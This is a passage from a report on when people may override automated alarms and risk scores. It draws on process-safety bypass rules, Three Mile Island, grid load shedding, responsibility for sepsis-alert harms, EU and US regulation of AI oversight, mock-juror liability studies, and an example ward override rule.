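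HSE recommended limiting alarms to a number that operators could monitor, making safety-critical ones easy to distinguish, displaying the state of the whole process, and providing training for prolonged emergencies. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, adds that plants should document the operator's response to each alarm. A refinery with far too many alarms may still lack one that it needs. For example, IChemE recommends a critical high-level alarm on the flare system's liquid drum that starts removing the liquid promptly.

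HSE then commissioned a survey of alarm systems at other plants. The survey informed EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published in 1999 and that later influenced ISA-18.2. The guide sets a limit of ten alarms in the ten minutes after a plant upset. The Milford Haven operators received more than twenty times that number.

Besides the alarms, HSE blamed the explosion on poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A better alarm system would still have left staff to decide whether to stop production. HSE therefore advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

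### Protection that acts without an operator

A safety instrumented system reduces that dependence by acting automatically. It has its own sensors, a controller and a device such as a valve, and it is usually separate from the equipment that runs the process. On the petrol tank, it closes the inlet at 14.5 metres. The international standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511.

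Usually, operators can shut the process down earlier than such a system would, but they can't prevent an automatic shutdown without a bypass, which temporarily disables the protection. Plants need bypasses because technicians have to test and repair sensors, often while the process is running.

Suppose a technician needs to replace the level sensor on the tank. Under IEC 61511 practice, the technician first obtains authorisation, usually from someone responsible for operating the plant safely. Staff then arrange substitute protection, for example by stationing a person at the tank with a radio and an instruction to stop the pump at a given level. The authorisation has a time limit, and staff who need longer must ask again. They record the bypass in a log so the next shift knows the automatic protection is off. IMCA's *UK HSE prosecution following 2011 fatal explosion in oil refinery* (2019)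 lists "Bypassing safety controls" among the oil industry's life-saving rules.

The time limit matters because a longer bypass adds more risk. If the system fails one time in 100 when it is needed, and the level reaches 14.5 metres once a year, the tank will overflow about once a century. If staff bypass the system for 1% of the year (less than four days) without substitute protection, they roughly double that year's risk of overflow. A single eight-hour bypass in a year raises it by about 9%. These figures assume that high levels are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which may be optimistic if the plant is already having trouble.

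A log can only list the bypasses that people know about. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck and petrol overflowed. The tank had an independent switch to stop the delivery, but it didn't work because staff hadn't fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They didn't understand that the switch needed it. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. Regular tests of the whole system, from sensor to valve, are the best way to find unintended bypasses.

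### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode a safety system that was working correctly. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water began to drain from the reactor. As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

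*Report Of The President's Commission* (1979), on the accident at Three Mile Island, found that much of the reactor core was without water for long periods and was severely damaged. It concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The operators did this because they had been trained not to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, fill up completely, and its water level was rising. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the plant had no instrument to measure the water in the reactor vessel, so staff assumed that a high level in the pressuriser meant the core was covered. In an earlier account, the NRC says that alarms were ringing and warning lights were flashing, but the operators did not realise they were losing coolant.

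The operators overrode a good signal because of a poor one. The pumps had started because pressure was falling, as it would in a leak, while the pressuriser level was only an indirect guide to the water around the core. Adam Hart's evidence, the dialysis catheter, was more closely related to the harm he feared.

The accident is a good argument against letting staff turn down emergency protection whenever they think it is unnecessary. But requiring a second signature might not have prevented it, because the President's Commission found that managers and engineers also struggled to understand what was happening. Removing operators' control entirely would create other dangers, since emergency pumps can start by mistake and injecting too much cold water can strain a reactor vessel.

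After the accident, the NRC limited when operators could override the emergency pumps. It told plants with similar reactors to keep the pumps running until certain measurements showed that the core had enough cooling. One condition was that the coolant be at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators could still reduce the flow, but no longer just because the pressuriser was full.

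### The right to break a nuclear plant's rules

US regulations also allow some departures from procedure. A nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are detailed limits on how staff may run it. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), the licence holder may take reasonable action that departs from these limits in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect the public adequately is "immediately apparent".

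That last condition depends on what was apparent at the time. Operators can therefore meet it even if an investigator, after months of studying the accident, finds a permitted action that would have worked.

Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* describes this operator as the lowest-ranking person who may do so. The plant gets a qualified second opinion without waiting for an executive. An airline captain, by contrast, can use emergency powers without anyone's prior approval. The plant must also notify the NRC promptly so the regulator can review the departure.

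In Hohfeld's terms, the rule gives the plant a liberty to depart from its licence conditions but not full immunity from punishment. The NRC could still decide that an action was unreasonable or that there was no real emergency. According to NRC papers from the rulemaking, Commissioner Roberts wanted the agency to consider the circumstances carefully before taking enforcement action against a plant that had used the rule.

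The rule would have done little to prevent the mistake at Three Mile Island, because the operators didn't recognise the emergency and thought they were following their training. The rule helps when staff understand the danger better than the procedure's writers did, and it assumes that at least one senior operator can tell when this is the case.

Regulations for newer kinds of reactor, in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* as of July 2026, contain much the same emergency power. They also allow load following, in which a plant changes its output to match demand on the electricity grid, but only if an automatic system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten the plant's safe operation. A hospital that let a score direct nurses' work could adopt the same condition, but it would have to give somebody on every shift the power to refuse.

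### Grid operators who cut off the power

Grid operators sometimes have to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, which the industry calls load shedding. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and generators may disconnect to avoid damage. *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to prevent a total collapse. Operators can also shed load manually when they see trouble coming. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, has circulated the standard that requires transmission operators' emergency plans to cover manual load shedding.

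*Transmission Operations*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires each company that runs a section of the high-voltage grid to keep that section reliable, either by acting itself or by instructing others. The company, called a transmission operator, has a duty to act as well as the power to do so, so it can't simply choose to wait. The companies it instructs must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements, and they must report when they can't. They may not refuse just because they think the instruction is unwise.

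*Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, from MRO, which oversees grid reliability in the middle of North America, explains how companies across a region share emergency power cuts. A coordinator uses real-time modelling to calculate how many megawatts to cut and divides the total among the local companies by percentages agreed in advance, so they don't have to argue about shares during the emergency. If the region must cut 1,000 megawatts, a company with a 12% share must cut 120. The companies confirm the instruction and then follow their own plans for which customers lose power.

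These powers matter most when the person using them has to cause certain harm to prevent an uncertain disaster. On 14 August 2003, a blackout in the United States and Canada cut off an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Investigators concluded that operators could have prevented it by shedding about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time, about 2% of what was eventually lost. But the people they disconnected would have had an obvious grievance, and there would have been no wider blackout to show that disconnecting them was necessary.

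The task force therefore recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. Its *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) records that Canadian authorities said their existing laws and rules gave enough protection, but in the United States some state regulators had offered only an informal view that operators were protected. The federal energy regulator would consider limits on liability case by case. The task force decided that no further action was needed but warned that retaliation could be "a powerful disincentive" to acting in time. Most of the protection the report describes is from liability, which might not help an operator whose employer resented the decision.

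NERC also requires transmission companies to let their system operators approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. The air traffic controller in the Überlingen collision was working without equipment that maintenance had disabled. A comparable rule for hospitals would let the nurse in charge of a shift postpone work that would interrupt the sepsis alerts.

### A measured level and an estimated risk

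A plant alarm usually reports something an instrument has measured, while a risk score estimates something that may not be true. If the tank's sensor is working, the petrol is at 13.8 metres when the alarm sounds. Six out of seven alerts from Epic's sepsis model can be wrong even when all the data are correct and the software is working as designed. A technician can fix a false tank alarm by repairing the sensor, but no repair would remove most false sepsis alerts.

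The tank alarm also involves a prediction, so the difference is one of degree. A level of 13.8 metres is harmless in itself, and the operator acts because the tank would overflow if the pump kept running. Anyone who knows the filling rate can check that prediction with simple arithmetic, which a nurse can't do for a score that combines 66 features of a patient's record.

The requirement to assign a response and an owner to each alarm applies to risk scores almost unchanged. Hospitals could also limit the total alerts each person receives. They would have to set the number for their own wards, because a nurse may need to walk to a bedside to check an alert that a plant operator could check on a screen. The rules for bypassing protection apply when a model is out of service for an update. The hospital could authorise the interruption, set a time limit, tell the next shift, and have staff check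 the most vulnerable patients more often until the model is back in service.

Other parts of the review are harder to complete for a risk score than for the tank alarm. The alarm has a few likely causes, so engineers can write down the right action for each. A high sepsis score might reflect an infection, leukaemia or dehydration, and the treatment for one could harm a patient with another. Staff should therefore usually respond to a high score by examining the patient, then base treatment on what they find. The examination is like checking the tank's second gauge, but it takes longer and is more likely to leave doubt.

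The time available is also uncertain. The petrol rises at a known rate, but one patient with a high score may deteriorate within an hour and another not at all. A hospital can set a deadline based on how quickly past patients typically deteriorated, but some patients will deteriorate sooner.

Hospitals would find it difficult to copy the NRC's solution after Three Mile Island for the same reason. The NRC could make operators wait for specific temperatures and pressures before they reduced emergency cooling, because operators can tell from those measurements whether the water is still liquid. No single measurement reliably rules out sepsis. A hospital can require evidence before staff dismiss an alert, but a clinician will often have to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

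## Who is responsible when someone acts on a score

A well-run plant names an owner for each alarm, so everyone knows who should respond when it sounds. If a tank overflows anyway, people will still argue about who is to blame and who should pay. English uses "responsible" for the duty to respond, the blame and the obligation to pay. In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the word's different meanings with a sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety. The captain got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he insisted that the storms were responsible.

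### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose a hospital's protocol calls for two litres of fluid after a sepsis alert, and an alert goes out for a patient whose kidneys have failed. A physician signs the prepared orders without reading the record, a nurse starts the fluids, and the patient dies with fluid in her lungs.

Someone caused a death if it would not have happened without what they did. They had the task of preventing it if that was part of their job. They are accountable if they must explain their conduct to somebody who can question and judge it. They deserve blame if they did wrong and had no good excuse, and they are liable if a court can make them pay.

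The table applies these five ideas to the people and organisations involved. The "threshold owner" is the person or committee that chose the alert threshold. The last column describes American law in general terms, and the details vary by state.

| | Part in causing the death | Task | Accountable to | Deserves blame if | Liable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its score flagged her | Build the model and report its accuracy | The hospital, sometimes a regulator | It hid known faults | A court finds the software defective or the developer careless |
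| Hospital | It tied fluids to the alert | Provide safe protocols and enough staff | Regulators and accreditors | Its managers ignored warnings about the protocol | It or its employees were negligent |
| Threshold owner | A higher threshold might not have flagged her | Weigh missed cases against false alerts | The hospital's managers | They knew fluids would follow and ignored the harm | Rarely in person, since a family would usually sue the hospital |
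| Nurse | Gave the fluids | Check the patient and carry out orders safely | Managers and the licensing board | They saw the danger and could have refused | A competent nurse would have stopped |
| Physician | Signed the order | Decide on treatment | The hospital and the medical board | They had time to check and didn't | A competent physician would have checked |

The second column doesn't show who is to blame, because all five parties contributed. The patient might have lived if the nurse had acted differently, but might equally have lived if the hospital had required a bedside check after the alert. People may still blame the nurse first because the nurse acted last.

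Blame and liability can also fall on different people. A hospital usually has to pay for a nurse's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. A physician who signs 100 sets of orders without reading them is equally careless each time, but is likely to be sued only over a set that kills a patient.

Any usable threshold will miss someone, so a missed patient is not enough to show that the threshold owner chose wrongly. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the middle threshold missed 4 of the 20 with sepsis, and whoever chose it could have known roughly how many it would miss. The threshold owner should still be able to explain why four missed cases were acceptable, and a family can't ask for that explanation if it never learns that someone chose the threshold.

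### Answering for what you cannot change

Nobody should be blamed for something they had no power to prevent. Management writers have long put this as a rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. In *Behind Human Error* (2010), David Woods and colleagues, who study accidents in complex systems, say that breaking this rule puts staff in a double bind. Staff have to answer for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think it requires, so critics can fault them afterwards whether they stayed within their authority or exceeded it.

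A nurse whose dialysis patient is flagged for sepsis can easily be blamed for either giving or withholding fluids. If the nurse gives the fluids and the patient's lungs fill, critics can say that a competent nurse would have noticed the catheter. If the nurse refuses and the patient dies of sepsis, critics can say that the nurse ignored an alert.

Woods had studied an early version of the problem in 1987 with Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett. They watched technicians diagnose faulty equipment with an expert system, software that applies rules written by specialists. The designers gave the technicians little say over the diagnosis, expecting them to gather data and carry out the software's instructions. But some faults were beyond the software's competence and some instructions were incomplete, so the design still relied on the technicians to understand the problem themselves and recover when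 the software failed.

Formal authority alone doesn't remove the double bind, since a physician with a queue of alerts may have no time to use that authority. A heavy workload partly excuses the physician and moves some of the blame to whoever set the workload. The physician still bears some of the blame, because a physician who knows that they are signing orders unread can at least report it.

The rule fits blame and discipline better than it fits liability. Courts make employers pay for their employees' negligence even though no employer controls everything employees do, partly because employers can buy insurance and change how people work. It is probably unjust for a nurse to lose their licence over an order they couldn't cancel, but it isn't necessarily unjust for a hospital to pay compensation.

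### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the nurses at Duke, calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and the Air France crash over the Atlantic, after which public accounts focused on the mistakes of the operators and pilots.

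A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard the idea can be to apply. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for when Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

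Vasquez took the criminal punishment for a failure that Uber had made more likely, which fits Elish's description. But Vasquez had a brake pedal and, by most accounts, enough time to use it. The nurse in the double bind has much less control. An operator who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone only to the extent that they lacked the information, time or power to prevent the harm.

Experiments suggest that the tendency is real. In a 2020 study of imaginary crashes involving cars controlled jointly by a driver and software, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the driver more than the software when both made a mistake.

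### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers worry that there may be nobody who can fairly take the blame. Andreas Matthias made roughly this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004).

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. Some machines learn their own rules from experience, so neither their makers nor their users can fully predict or control them.
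3. The machines themselves can't be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The second premise is weaker for a sepsis score than for the machines Matthias had in mind. Hospital models usually stay fixed between updates, and their error rates can be measured. Once researchers had tested the first Epic model at the University of Michigan, anyone could know that about 88% of its alerts would be wrong, even though nobody there could have predicted which ones.

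That also gives a reason to doubt the first premise. The owner of a dog that often bites can't predict whom it will bite next, but this doesn't excuse taking it to a playground. Similarly, a hospital that ties a risky treatment to an alert that is usually wrong can foresee the kind of harm, even if it can't foresee which patient will be harmed. Matthias's argument is strongest for a failure that careful testing couldn't have revealed, such as one caused by a new disease. But when a drug has a side effect that no trial could have detected, most people regard it as an accident with nobody at fault.

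Another reply is that responsibility can disappear, but that the organisation is to blame rather than the learning software. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The fluids case fits this description well, because the committee that chose the threshold never saw the patient and the nurse had never seen the committee's figures. A simple score worked out on paper could have the same effect if a hospital divided the work the same way.

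Distinguishing the five kinds of responsibility also helps because a gap in one needn't be a gap in the others. A legislature can require the developer or hospital to compensate patients even if no one was careless, and a hospital can make a named manager explain every serious failure. Neither measure gives a grieving family a person who deserves blame. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016 and warned that people who want to punish someone could target the wrong person. If he is right, responsibility gaps may help create moral crumple zones.

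### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for preventing such gaps. They were responding mainly to the debate on autonomous weapons but meant the conditions to apply more widely.

Under the *tracking* condition, the system, which includes staff and procedures as well as software, must respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Kidney failure is a strong reason to withhold two litres of fluid. If the patient would have received the fluids whether or not her kidneys worked, the system failed to track that reason. Giving a nurse the power to stop the fluids would correct this without any change to the software.

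The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and to recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. A committee chair could meet it by approving fluids as the response to an alert, knowing that about six alerts in seven are false and accepting that they must defend that decision. If the chair thought an alert would lead only to a bedside check, and the people who wrote the protocol never asked how accurate the alerts were, perhaps nobody would meet the condition.

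The tracing condition mainly concerns what a person understands. A hospital could therefore train someone thoroughly and name them as responsible without letting them change the threshold, which would recreate the double bind. The tracking condition offers some protection, because it would not be met if that person's reasons had no effect on what the system did.

### When producing a score is itself a decision

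The EU's Court of Justice faced the problem of divided responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. SCHUFA in effect argued that the rule didn't apply to it because it made no decision.

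The judges disagreed, reasoning that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's software calculated that probability automatically, and according to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision because the banks relied heavily on it.

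They also worried that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in people's right to information. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. SCHUFA had that information but wouldn't have had to provide it under this rule, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker. The bank made the decision but generally wouldn't have the information, so an applicant might have been unable to get it from either company.

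The ruling means that a score with this much influence is unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract, national or EU law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. People must also have safeguards, including a way to get a human to intervene and to contest the result. In a 2025 case, the same court held that the explanation given to the person must describe the procedure and principles actually used, and that sending them a complex formula isn't enough.

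Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, notes that the judges' least obvious step was treating the score as a decision at all, and that they based this on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. So whether a score's producer makes a "decision" can depend on what someone else does with the score. The Polish job-centre clerks' record of changing fewer than one profile in 100 would be good evidence that software was deciding, while the Johns Hopkins clinicians' record of confirming only 38% of the sepsis alerts they evaluated would be good evidence against it. An override log could become important evidence in such a case, although the judges didn't set a percentage.

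A sepsis score also differs from SCHUFA's because the hospital may be legally responsible for both producing the score and acting on it. No second organisation would then share the responsibility, but the hospital could still be asked whether its staff really make the decisions. Article 22 is stricter about health data, which automated decisions may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

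### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would rewrite Article 22. Among other changes, it would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

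Member states were apparently unconvinced. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. But White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that talks on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing article therefore still applied in early December 2026.

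### Oversight by people with authority

The EU's AI Act comes closer to following the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

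A hospital that named a bedside nurse as overseer but required a physician's permission to cancel anything would have trouble showing that the nurse had the necessary authority. But the Act doesn't define how much authority is enough. A hospital could formally grant the power and then discourage staff from using it, as happened in several of the cases described earlier.

Articles 14 and 26 did not yet apply in December 2026. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers the first three sections of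 the chapter on high-risk AI, which include both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Systems that triage emergency patients are on the stand-alone list. A ward sepsis score that counts as a medical device would more likely fall under the 2028 date. Developers may face liability sooner, because a revised EU directive on defective products is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless.

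### When American regulators leave the check to the clinician

American law relies more heavily on the individual clinician. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last updated on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the exclusion.

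The most important condition for risk scores is that the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A tool that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind its advice might meet this condition, but a score that combines 66 features without showing how would be unlikely to meet it.

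The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgent decisions as a separate reason to deny the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a clinician can review the software's reasoning, but still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

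Little has probably changed in practice for sepsis scores. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* cites the FDA's example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, which remains a regulated device. A score that predicts sepsis within hours seems very similar. But guidance doesn't bind companies, and regulation came late to this field. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, about six years after Epic released its first model.

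The condition is a sensible way to divide responsibility. If clinicians can check the software's reasoning, they can catch its mistakes, and regulators can concentrate on software that nobody can check. But busy clinicians may not check, or may miss the error if they do, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. The exemption would then leave them responsible for software that no regulator had reviewed.

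The American "learned intermediary" doctrine has a similar effect. Makers of drugs and many medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician. If courts extended this to risk scores, a developer that disclosed a 14% positive predictive value to clinicians would have a good defence against a claim that it failed to warn, and a clinician who acted on a false alert would be easier to sue.

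### Rules for hospitals and insurers

Some American rules place the duty on the organisation that chooses the tool. *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires health programmes that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Since risk scores very often include age, the duty must cover a large share of them. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that it also covers paper flowcharts for triage.

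This fits the rule about authority well, because hospitals choose their tools and can investigate them, while a nurse usually can do neither. But "reasonable efforts" is a modest requirement, and a hospital could meet it and still use a score that works worse for one group of patients.

Section 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list Section 92.210 among the provisions affected and confirms that the rest of the regulation still applies. How vigorously the government will enforce it is less certain. Before the compliance deadline of 1 May 2025, the American College of Radiology reported that changed priorities and a reorganisation at the health department had made the department's intentions less clear.

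California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so the law works much like a one-way override, requiring human judgement only where a mistake could deprive someone of care.

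Requiring a professional to make the decision doesn't guarantee that they will give it much thought. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process was for reviewing routine claims after treatment and didn't deny anyone care. The California law would also do little by itself to prevent a target like the one reported at naviHealth, since a licensed reviewer could sign each denial.

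### What mock jurors decide

Staff may worry less about the wording of these rules than about how a jury would judge their decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient had come to harm after treatment with a cancer drug. An AI had recommended either a standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice.

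When the AI recommended the standard dose, physicians who accepted the advice were safer from blame than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not protect physicians in the same way. Participants seemed to care both whether the treatment was normal and whether the physician had followed the advice. A physician who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore have little to gain from overriding the AI, even to give ordinary care.

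Radiologists have more reason for concern when they miss a disease that the AI found. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* describes a study, published in NEJM AI in 2025, in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist had no AI, in others an AI had also missed the abnormality, and in others the AI had detected it. AZmed reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the abnormality.

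The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look again. How much more reason depends on how often the AI's warnings are right, which jurors don't normally know.

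Bernstein and colleagues told some participants the AI's error rates. Those participants judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Error rates would also matter a great deal in a sepsis case, because a dismissed alert looks less damning to someone who knows that six out of seven such alerts are false.

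How clinicians work can also change the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by the same team, gave 282 people a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the scan had been reviewed once, compared with 53% if the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions. Participants may have taken the second look as a sign of care, but Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study didn't examine their reasons.

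One of the researchers, law professor Brian Sheppard, suggests in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such results when they choose a workflow or decide whether to settle a case. A second review might also catch more bleeds, which would be a better reason to require it. But a hospital could adopt it mainly for its effect on jurors, and the extra reading would then take time away from other patients.

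In these experiments, individuals judged short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the percentages can't predict verdicts. They may still affect behaviour, because lawyers settle claims according to what they expect a jury to do, and clinicians hear about the results.

### What the fear of blame encourages

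This could distort decisions, as in the earlier sepsis example. The nurse did more good than harm by overriding 64 alerts, even though three of those patients had sepsis, but a nurse who thought only about lawsuits would treat all 64. If one of the three died, the family's lawyer would find the dismissed alert in the record. The other 61 would never know that the nurse had spared them needless treatment, so none of them would testify in the nurse's defense.

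Participants in the radiology study were less likely to find a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when the AI had missed it too than when the AI had found it. A clinician who fears blame therefore has less reason to look hard at a patient whom the software has not flagged. In the terms used earlier, fear of liability encourages both compliance and reliance, even for patients about whom the clinician has better information than the score provides.

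Pressure to follow an alert will save lives if the alert is usually right, and some clinicians dismiss good alerts too readily. But a jury can judge a clinician just as harshly for dismissing an alert whether 14% or 80% of such alerts are true, unless someone tells the jury the rate.

If a hospital measures the score's accuracy on its own patients, the result could protect a nurse who reasonably dismissed an alert. But if the accuracy is low, the patient's lawyer may ask why the hospital bought the model, who chose the threshold, and why the protocol tied a dangerous treatment to the alert. The hospital may therefore prefer not to measure accuracy, even though its nurses would be better protected if it did.

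## How to write, monitor and revise an override rule

A hospital that ties work to a risk score needs a written rule for when staff may override the score. The table gives an example rule for the sepsis score discussed earlier, which issues 114 alerts among 1,000 ward patients, 16 of them true. The last column shows which parts of the rule rest on evidence and which rest on judgement alone.

### A rule for one ward

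| Question | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert? | The patient's nurse and physician, with the main reasons for it and the share of such alerts that are true | Judgement on the recipients, evidence on the contents |
| Who must respond, and how fast? | The nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes, and nobody starts treatment on the alert alone | Evidence, except the time limit |
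| Who may decline, and on what grounds? | After the examination, the nurse may decline treatment that looks unnecessary or dangerous. Kidney failure is a listed exception to the fluids | Evidence, mostly from outside hospitals |
| Who may do more? | Anyone, including relatives, may call for an urgent review at any score | Evidence |
| How long does declining last? | Four hours, or until the score rises sharply | Judgement |
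| What do staff record? | One line on what they found and did, whether or not they decline | Evidence |
| Who settles a disagreement? | A physician, at the bedside within 30 minutes. The disputed treatment waits | Judgement |
| What if nobody answers? | The charge nurse gets the alert after 30 minutes and the rapid response team after 60 | Evidence, except the times |
| Who may change the threshold? | A named physician and a named senior nurse together, after a test on the hospital's own patients | Evidence for the test, judgement on the owners |
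| Who may suspend the score? | The senior nurse or physician on duty, for up to 12 hours. A hospital committee can withdraw it | Judgement |

The first line follows Stanford, where neither the nurse nor the physician could dismiss an alert for the other, because the hospital comparisons didn't show which recipient is best. Staff need the reasons for an alert so they can check it. Melissa Beebe couldn't check her patient's alert without them. Staff also need to know what share of alerts are true, because the same bedside finding can justify declining an alert when 14% are true but not when 30% are.

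The nurse examines the patient first because, in the earlier calculation, treating all 114 patients produced a net benefit of 46 units, and checking each one for a reassuring sign raised it to 80. The right to decline is based on the experience of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who caught wrong scores because they could see the records. The listed exception is modelled on the ones that tell pilots when to disregard TCAS. Anyone may ask for more because reviewers called under Martha's Rule often changed the treatment of patients whose scores had raised no alarm. Everyone writes the same line because the Home Office's form took up staff time only when they disagreed.

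The rule limits each decision to decline to four hours because Epic's model did hardly better than chance when alerts were muted for eight hours in a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues. Nobody has tested the four-hour period. A physician must settle disagreements because Adam Hart had a physician to settle his only by luck. Holding the treatment until the physician decides protects a patient like Hart's, but half an hour without fluids could harm someone in shock. A ward with many patients at risk of shock might let the physician decide by phone.

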